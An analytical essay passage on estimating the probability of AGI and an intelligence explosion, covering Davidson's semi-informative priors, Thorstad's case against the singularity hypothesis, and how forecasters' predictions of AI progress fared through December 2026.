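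The sceptic can apply the formula to the history of new worlds without counting past predictions. If nothing in the roughly 7,000 years since 5000 BC counts as a new world, the chance of one in the next century is 100/7,100, or 1.4 percent. If the Industrial Revolution counts as one success, the chance of another century without a new world becomes 1/(1 + t/T)², and the chance of a new world roughly doubles to 2.8 percent.

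Both figures treat a century of the Bronze Age as equal to a century of modern science. When Davidson tested very early starting dates for AGI, he weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that all the years from 5000 BC to 1956 were equivalent to only 139 to 220 modern years. With those weights and no successes, the chance of a new world in the next hundred modern years would be between 26 and 32 percent. The formula gives the same answer whether we count in years or months, but a different one if we weight each year by how much people were doing.

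## What prior does the method give for human-level AI and for a Singularity after it?

The formulas for a record with no successes don't specify the first-trial probability, and the answer for AGI depends mostly on that number. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy is the fullest attempt to choose it from reference classes. He estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and other choices he considered plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent. These figures are now out of date because he counted failures only up to the end of 2020.

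Davidson asked readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year, this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computation they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what this person should have believed about AGI in 2021.

### Four classes and a starting probability

Davidson used four reference classes and graded how informative he found each one:

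| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of serious scientific fields | Above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| Transformative technologies that fields are trying to build now | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

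He listed 11 goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. If AGI were typical of that list, N would be about 76, giving an even chance of success within 75 years. But the list leaves out fields that failed, and AGI may be harder than most goals. He tried to allow for this with a cautious figure of 1/300, which implies a 25 percent chance of success in the first century of work. His lower limit of 1/3,000 implies only 3 percent, and he thought it would be hard to defend giving a serious field less than that.

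The technologies that researchers are trying to build now have no results to count, so Davidson used them to check that his method doesn't give absurd answers elsewhere. Suppose there are ten such projects, each as transformative as AGI. If the method gave each of them a good chance, we should expect several upheavals per decade. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 of the ten to succeed in ten years, or less than 5 percent each, and took this to mean a first-trial probability below 1/100. The two figures are consistent for a project that has already failed for a century, because a first-trial probability of 1/100 would then give it a 10/209, or 4.8 percent, chance of success in the next decade. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced the report, suggested mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality as other technologies that should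 get this kind of prior. Davidson put very little trust in the exact limits from this class.

The class of transformative developments addresses taw's worry that the predicted change is too big. Davidson assumed that two such developments have occurred, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to how much technology advances that year. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so its chance must be lower than the chance of any transformation at all. This gave him an upper limit of 1/130 for AGI. Unlike Davidson, taw counted beliefs rather than events, and arrived at zero. The weakness of the class is that it contains only two events, and Davidson conceded that perhaps neither had as large an effect as AGI would.

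The conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts studied how long well-known conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He did not combine the four with a formula. He favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and said that if he had to pick a number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. He also picked these classes because he could get a number out of them, so they may not be the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including wild ambitions from ancient times such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. That list would have been closer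 to taw's, although people have since flown to the moon.

With N = 300, 64 years of failure by the end of 2020 and 16 more years to come, the formula from the previous section gives

16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%

The result for other starting points is:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
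| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

The easiest way to choose a row is probably to look at the middle column. Few people have an opinion about whether AGI had a 1 in 300 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in 1957, but many could say whether a century of work seemed likely to be enough to build it.

### Counting researchers and computation

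Calendar years are a crude measure of research effort. Counting them gives 1957, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2019, when more than 22,000 researchers published on it. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, so that going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He used percentages because he did not know, even to within a factor of ten, how much work AGI would take.

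On this definition, a field whose workforce grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a field that grows faster gets more of them. The number of researchers in the United States had grown by about 4.3 percent a year since 1930, and Davidson took this as the normal rate. AI research seemed to be growing by about 11 percent a year. One year of AI research therefore contains roughly as many trials as 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 failed years count as 160, and the next 16 count as 40:

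40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 40/499 ≈ 8.0%

Davidson's own calculation gave 7.9 percent, almost double the result for calendar years. With N as large as 300, the extra failures lower the estimate only a little, and the extra future attempts raise it by more. The result depends a good deal on the choice of normal rate, and is only 5.1 percent if fields typically grow by 8.6 percent a year.

The figure is higher still when a trial is defined as a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion, and Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. Spending was also rising. The largest system of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million to train, and he considered budgets of $100 million and $100 billion for 2036.

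Davidson needed a way to compare computation with research. OpenAI had found that better methods cut the computation needed for one image recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computation. Total research on AI had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. This gave a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 with the smaller budget and 13 percent with the larger.

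Davidson averaged these results with others that used the human brain or the whole of evolution as a guide to how much computation AGI might need. Those ranged from 9 to 29 percent, and the overall average was 15 percent. Some are high because they start counting only when computers became powerful enough for AGI to seem feasible, which leaves out most of the failures. Davidson admitted that the biological comparisons depart from the spirit of the report. They depend on a theory of what AGI requires, which is an inside view.

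His final estimate gives 30 percent of the weight to each way of counting and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible:

0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% = 8.1%

He then reduced the weight on the methods that had given AGI the highest probability of arriving before 2021, which brought the result to about 7.5 percent. For the low end of his range, he started from 1/1,000, ignored computation and gave a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible. For the high end, he started from 1/100, relied mostly on researchers and computation, and began most of the counts around 2000. His low, central and high assumptions gave probabilities of 5, 20 and 35 percent for AGI by 2100.

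The possibility that AGI is impossible has the same role as "never" in Haldane's prior, but the years without AGI raise its probability much less. Someone who began with a 20 percent credence that AGI is impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/300 should have raised that credence only to 23 percent by the end of 2020, because 64 years without AGI are unsurprising if it is possible but will probably take centuries. Someone who had expected AGI quickly, with a first-trial probability of 1/10, should have raised the same credence from 20 to 67 percent.

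### Objections to the method

Davidson published three academic reviews with the report. One reviewer called it the most serious attempt to estimate the date of AGI that they had seen, but would not have bet money on its conclusions. The reviewer thought the central figure was as reasonable as any other single number, but objected to using a single number at all. A single probability doesn't distinguish a coin we know to be fair from one we know nothing about, because both have a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted priors and choose actions with a rule that accounts for the disagreement among them.

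In his reply, Davidson worked through a case in which this would matter, a decision about whether to invest in AI safety. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while doing nothing is worth 1 either way. Only one of five equally credible forecasts is that AGI is near. On average, investing is worth 3/5 and doing nothing is worth 1, so under the usual rule we would not invest. But if we do nothing and AGI is near, we lose 2 compared with the better choice, whereas if we invest and AGI is far off, we lose only 1. Under a rule that keeps the worst regret small, we would therefore invest. Averaging the five forecasts into one probability hides this choice, which is a good reason to report the range of 1 to 18 percent along with the 8 percent.

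Other criticisms concerned how much the method relies on judgement. One review complained that the decimal place in an estimate of 7.3 percent gave a false impression of precision. Robin Hanson began *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with those in which readers have to dig for them. Davidson himself called the weights intuitive and several other inputs highly subjective, and encouraged readers to enter their own in an online tool that came with the report.

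Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, also says that the method depends very heavily on the first-trial probability. The guide mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for this probability as 4 percent. His best guess was 1/300, which leads to a 4 percent chance by 2036. Starting from 4 percent, or 1/25, would have given 16/104, or 15 percent.

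A commenter on the guide's LessWrong version called the resulting prior "useless". The commenter argued that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", so such a trial can't have a sensible probability, and certainly not one related to the success of every later trial. Another commenter was sympathetic but replied that Davidson relaxes the assumption later in the report and finds that doing so makes little difference.

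The model doesn't depend on anyone making a well-defined attempt at AGI each year, though the complaint is right that nobody made one in 1957. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means that, when research began, AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years. We can discuss that claim without mentioning trials, and every later probability in the model follows from it.

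The assumption that each year has the same underlying chance is harder to defend. Davidson compared it with a stepwise model, and also tried splitting the task into independent parts while keeping the chance of AGI in the first century at 25 percent. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two parts and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because a task with many parts is very unlikely to be finished in its early decades, so more of the 25 percent falls in the later ones.

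These figures assume we have no idea how many parts are finished. Suppose instead we know that three independent parts are missing, and that by Laplace's rule each has a 20 percent chance of being finished by 2036. The chance that all three will be finished by then is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If only one part were missing, it would be 20 percent. Knowing how many parts are missing can therefore change the answer by a factor of 25, but Davidson decided in advance not to use that knowledge.

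### The evidence left out

The report excludes everything AI systems have achieved, comparisons between AI and human abilities, the opinions of AI researchers, and estimates of how much of the way to AGI we have come. Davidson left this evidence out because he wanted a starting point that people could then adjust for it, and he acknowledged that some would consider it the most important evidence there is.

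Davidson thought that leaving out evidence about AI made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of 2021 were clearly a long way from AGI. He suggested that readers who were sure AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025 count the years until then as failures in advance, which lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. Models that did use evidence about AI tended to predict AGI sooner. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled that another Open Philanthropy report, which estimated the computation needed for AGI by comparison with the brain, put the median about 30 years away, and that Davidson's prior implied a significantly longer wait. According to Epoch AI's summary, his prior doesn't reach 50 percent until after 2100.

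We can now repeat the calculation for the end of 2026. If AGI as Davidson defines it has not arrived, there have been 70 failed years and ten remain:

10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%

The estimate has fallen by more than a third since the end of 2020, almost entirely because six of the sixteen years have passed. Six more years without AGI are also evidence that it is difficult, but this evidence lowers the chance for the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370. If we count researchers instead of years, and their number has kept growing by 11 percent a year, the estimate is 25/499, or 5 percent.

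The rule counts the years from 2021 to 2026 as six failures, just like six years in the 1970s when AI made little progress. Someone isolated since 1956 would have no reason to treat them differently. But the rest of us have seen AI systems take on a growing share of the tasks in Davidson's definition, so 2.6 percent would be a poor forecast for 2036. It is still usable as a prior, because we can calculate from it how strong the other evidence has to be. The odds are 10 to 369, so an even chance of AGI by 2036 would require evidence about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't.

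### From AGI to an intelligence explosion

All of these figures are for AGI only. To get the probability of an intelligence explosion by the same date, we have to multiply them by the chance that an explosion follows by then if AGI arrives. Anyone who accepts Davidson's 8 percent for AGI by 2036 therefore can't assign more than 8 percent to an explosion by then.

The record of failures doesn't help us estimate the probability of a Singularity given AGI. Nobody has built AGI, so there are no trials to count, and the rule returns whatever first-trial probability we put in. Hanson's growth modes suggest that very large accelerations are possible, but not that AGI would cause one. The estimate therefore depends mostly on inside-view arguments about how machines would improve themselves.

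Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a detailed case for a low probability of a Singularity. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude beyond ours. Even ordinary exponential growth may be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most people who predict an explosion expect something much faster.

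Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. He starts from the principle that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, then argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove the problem, because the remaining ideas would still be difficult.

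He also expects bottlenecks. If we can make nine-tenths of a process as fast as we like but can't speed up the last tenth at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations will probably stay slow for a long time. There are also physical limits, since the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms across.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computation has brought only linear gains.

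These reasons differ in strength. The evidence about linear gains depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic: every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. The argument from bottlenecks rules out unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of AI research into one. The argument about ideas is the strongest, because a small effect adds up over many rounds. If each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, capability grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if each gain is a tenth smaller than the one before (10 percent, 9 percent, 8.1 percent and so on), capability never reaches three times its starting level.

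### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad tests two well-known defences of the explosion against these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, the gains in the example stay at 10 percent or grow, and an explosion follows as long as each generation is built quickly enough. Chalmers supported the claim by comparing Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average person. He considered the difference between them relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

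Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show whether the gains would continue through many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many people of Turing's time were more intelligent than Turing, Thorstad says, but far worse at designing computers. Both replies seem right, but they show only that Chalmers's claim is unproven.

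The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad sets it out, the speed of improvement is a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that work one unit of improvement takes. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², which is Sandberg's equation with φ = 2, and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

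Bostrom had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. If the first AGI were a copy of a human brain in software, programmers could soon simplify it and make it run faster. An AI could also read a whole library, or run on more and better hardware. Thorstad accepts that such things could happen, but sees no reason why they should keep happening until the machine is far more intelligent than we are. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight might complete the design, or that an AI might pass some threshold of general reasoning and then improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these suggestions only restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will occur.

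Bostrom appealed to history to argue for falling recalcitrance. If a constant amount of work doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same work, so the work needed per unit of capacity halves. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold rather than staying constant, and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence.

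The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the 18-fold rise is in the effort needed for each doubling, while Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit. A doubling in 2014 added more than a million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, so the effort per added transistor still fell enormously. Thorstad's case therefore depends on his second objection. If intelligence rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of hardware, recalcitrance has gone up 18-fold and Bostrom's argument fails, but he is nearly right if intelligence rises in proportion to the hardware. Neither of them has a measure of intelligence that could show which is true.

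### Replies to Thorstad

Davidson has since joined this debate with *Rebooting the singularity*, written with a co-author who posts as cdkg. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it, and is much less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend strong growth, using evidence about past progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions under which it would occur.

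When they posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum for comment, much of the discussion was about whether doubling computation would be equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. A critic pointed out that language models need exponentially more computation for linear gains in accuracy. The critic also noted that identical copies share the same blind spots, so a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would be a "groupthink factory". The co-author replied that the copies would work on different problems in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. The co-author added that a firm has to settle for weaker candidates as it hires more people, whereas every copy of its best engineer is as good as the original. The critic conceded that the first few copies would add about as much as the original, but expected diminishing returns after that.

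They also discussed r, which measures roughly how many times a technology's performance doubles each time the total research put into it doubles. If AI systems do the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. For software that solves linear programming problems, a standard kind of optimisation, the 90 percent confidence range for r was 0.82 to 2.42 after the critic corrected a misplaced decimal point. Most of that range is above 1, but it includes values at which progress would slow down, and it comes from one narrow kind of software that human researchers improved.

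*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position in between. It judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly and by enough to matter for safety. Thorstad argues against the strong hypothesis, but he says that weaker claims about economic growth, though contentious, deserve serious consideration.

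The conditional probability therefore depends heavily on what must follow AGI to count as a Singularity. Suppose someone accepts Davidson's 20 percent for AGI by 2100 and is persuaded by Thorstad. They might think that, if AGI arrives, there is a 2 percent chance of growth of several orders of magnitude and a 40 percent chance of a few years of research at ten times the present speed (I invented both numbers for illustration). Their overall probability would be 0.4 percent for the extreme version and 8 percent for the milder one.

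## How have recent forecasts of AI fared, and how far should the results move a prior?

Davidson's prior leaves out everything AI systems have done, so anyone who starts from it still has to decide how far that evidence should move them. One way to judge is to compare AI's progress with what people expected. Several groups have made numerical forecasts since 2021, and many of the dates they forecast for have now passed. Most forecasters underestimated progress, especially in mathematics.

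### Gold at the olympiad

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve forecasts, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) counts 80 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on AI and other risks. They last changed their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

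By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Some of these concerned AI, and four of them were about its results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. One of the four asked in which year an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

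| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

About one in 43 events with a probability of 2.3 percent should happen, so the olympiad result alone proves little. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the four results were independent, the probability of all four would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models raised all four scores, so the misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

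Superforecasters had been surprised before, in a 2021 contest that Cotra and Piper (2023) describe in *Language models surprised us*. They predicted that the best score on MATH in June 2022 would be about 13 percent and thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50 percent. Jacob Steinhardt, the researcher who ran the contest, had expected an even lower score than they did. Extending the trend would not have helped much, because the best published score was about 7 percent until a single paper appeared the day before the deadline. Steinhardt made new forecasts in 2022, and the scores a year later fell near the middle of his predicted ranges.

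The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in both fields, so they were more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

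Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but showed no advantage over trend extrapolation.

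This is good evidence for the habit of mind behind taw's argument, at least over a few years. But someone who had assumed no change would have missed all four AI results. A rule that does well across many subjects can still do badly on the one in question, and pooled scores hide this. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no overall bias in one set of AI forecasts, because the forecasters' underestimates of scores on AI tests offset their overestimates of computation and the number of publications.

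### Whether base rates were to blame

Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, but we need to know the reasons for their forecasts before we can conclude that the outside view caused their errors.

Hadshar collects the reasons the tournament's teams gave for their AGI timelines. Some were close to taw's. One team noted that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years without allowing for the difficulties. Others cited Kurzweil's failed predictions, or said that technology forecasts usually err towards optimism. The teams also gave reasons specific to AI. They doubted that larger models would keep improving, pointed out that most human behaviour has not been digitised for models to learn from, and expected that combining several abilities in one system would be hard. These reasons concern AGI, so they don't explain what went wrong with the olympiad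 forecasts.

The spending forecasts show a similar mixture. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. According to a commenter on *Language models surprised us*, participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, which is a no-change forecast. They also argued that companies were cutting costs and that a shortage of text would keep models small, which are inside views. The experts started much higher and lowered their forecasts after discussion.

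The best evidence that base rates held forecasts down comes from a later survey. In August and September 2025, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many experts who gave low probabilities stressed that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Those who gave high probabilities mostly ignored base rates or argued that AI made them irrelevant.

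One solution in 25 years is a base rate of 0.04 a year, so the chance of at least one more in five years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. That is very close to the panel's 20 percent, although it covers a solution by anyone, with or without AI.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, rejected the 25-year figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he points out that the problems are much older than the prize, perhaps 100 years old on average. Seven problems over 100 years make 700 problem-years with one solution. The chance of a solution to one of the remaining six in five years would then be about 4 percent, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

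Mayland nevertheless gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's median. He was influenced most by a January 2025 statement from the head of Google DeepMind that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Counting solved problems could not help Mayland decide how far to trust a chief executive talking about his own company.

AI solved one of the problems in September 2026. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for such a result, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance of it by the end of 2027.

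The panel's question for 2027 will still almost certainly resolve as "no". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, and it took about seven years to accept the first. Mayland had noticed this rule and put only 2 percent on 2027. So some low forecasts for 2027 will earn good scores because of the prize's rules, even though AI had done the mathematics more than a year earlier. The forecasts for 2030 are a better test of how people thought about AI, and the low ones already look too low.

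Relying on base rates therefore seems to have contributed to the error in this case. But the forecasters who gave low estimates also made an inside-view argument, that existing methods could not produce new mathematical ideas, and this was wrong too.

### One year ahead

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a publication on AI progress, about what would happen by the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts with the results.

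| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
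| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. This gave some respondents a little help with the benchmark questions. Even so, these are good forecasts of changes that a no-change rule would have missed completely.

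The respondents' largest error was about revenue. The survey's starting figure was several months old, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The outdated figure doesn't fully explain the error, since even tripling the true one would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, which it did.

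Here, AI enthusiasts underestimated the technology's commercial importance and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. One might expect enthusiasts to exaggerate its commercial importance and get the technical details right.

We can't conclude that their belief in early AGI made them accurate. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. If anything, the second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was likewise almost uncorrelated with their views of the risks by 2100. People who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree about whether that progress will lead to AGI.

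Todd explains that his own forecasts were too low because, early in 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. He often chose a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Kahneman and Tversky's correction also gives a halfway figure when ρ is 0.5, and choosing one is sensible if unusual results are partly luck.

He also misjudged how test scores rise. If they follow an S-shaped curve, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a system that has only just begun to score on a test may be closer to mastering it than it looks.

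### The position in December 2026

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest sign of how far AI has come. In September OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

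A few days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

Mathematics suits AI because a machine can check the answer. Paid work is messier, but AI has improved at that too. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The odds of success have risen roughly 27-fold in a little over a year, from 1:39 to about 7:10, though the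 agent still fails on more than half of the projects.

Progress has been uneven. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Cotra scored the predictions in August in *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and found AI well ahead of them in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and only roughly on track in practical organisation. Cotra had given AI an 80 percent chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. In August it was unclear whether any system could do this, and none could organise a wedding.

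Overall, the milestones seemed to be arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than Cotra had predicted. But Cotra did not think this should automatically raise the probability of the most extreme outcomes, and pointed out that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The same bias affects almost every test in this section. Benchmarks need questions with answers that somebody can mark, so they tend to leave out the work of deciding what the question is, which is much of a manager's job.

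The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the LEAP panel's forecasts from April and May, before the best of the mathematical results. The forecasts concern AI that beats nine in ten professionals on nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

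Since those dates leave out the 20 percent chance of no such AI this century, they are not the dates by which the panel saw an even chance. For the experts, the probability by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. They also gave a 25 percent chance of its arriving by 2039 if it came before 2100, which makes about 20 percent overall. (Multiplying medians like this is only approximate.)

The panel's forecasts of AI's effects were bolder. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, the experts on average gave a 24 percent chance that AI would by 2040 reach level 9, the same level as agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would reach level 10, the same as the rise of humans. Superforecasters, who have some of the best records at predicting ordinary events, gave 23 and 8.5 percent. They therefore put almost a third of their probability on an outcome that taw would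 have called a new world. But they earned those records mostly on questions about the next few months or years, and nobody can score these forecasts before 2040.

### What is left of taw's class

Because software now completes two-fifths of a set of paid projects, AGI no longer belongs in taw's class of technology that "isn't even remotely here", even if the remaining three-fifths turn out to be much harder. taw's low success rate for remote technologies may still be right for immersive virtual reality or teleportation, but it is no longer the relevant figure for AGI, just as the survival rate of all new companies doesn't apply to one that is already profitable.

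This shows that a forecaster has to keep checking whether a case still fits its class. Many of the people who gave low forecasts for mathematics relied on records from a time when only humans could do it. None of this shows that taw was careless in 2010 to put AI in a class with a low success rate, because such a class will have some successes and one of them doesn't refute the rate.

None of these results is a Singularity. AGI would also require AI to handle tasks that are hard to specify and projects on which it still fails. An intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier, and neither a proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor a score on freelance work measures that. The faster progress since 2024 is some evidence that this is happening, but more money and new training methods could also have produced it. Evidence of a new growth mode would have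 to appear in economic output, where AI's effects are still small, as most forecasters expected. Todd also correctly expected most of the economy to carry on much as before.

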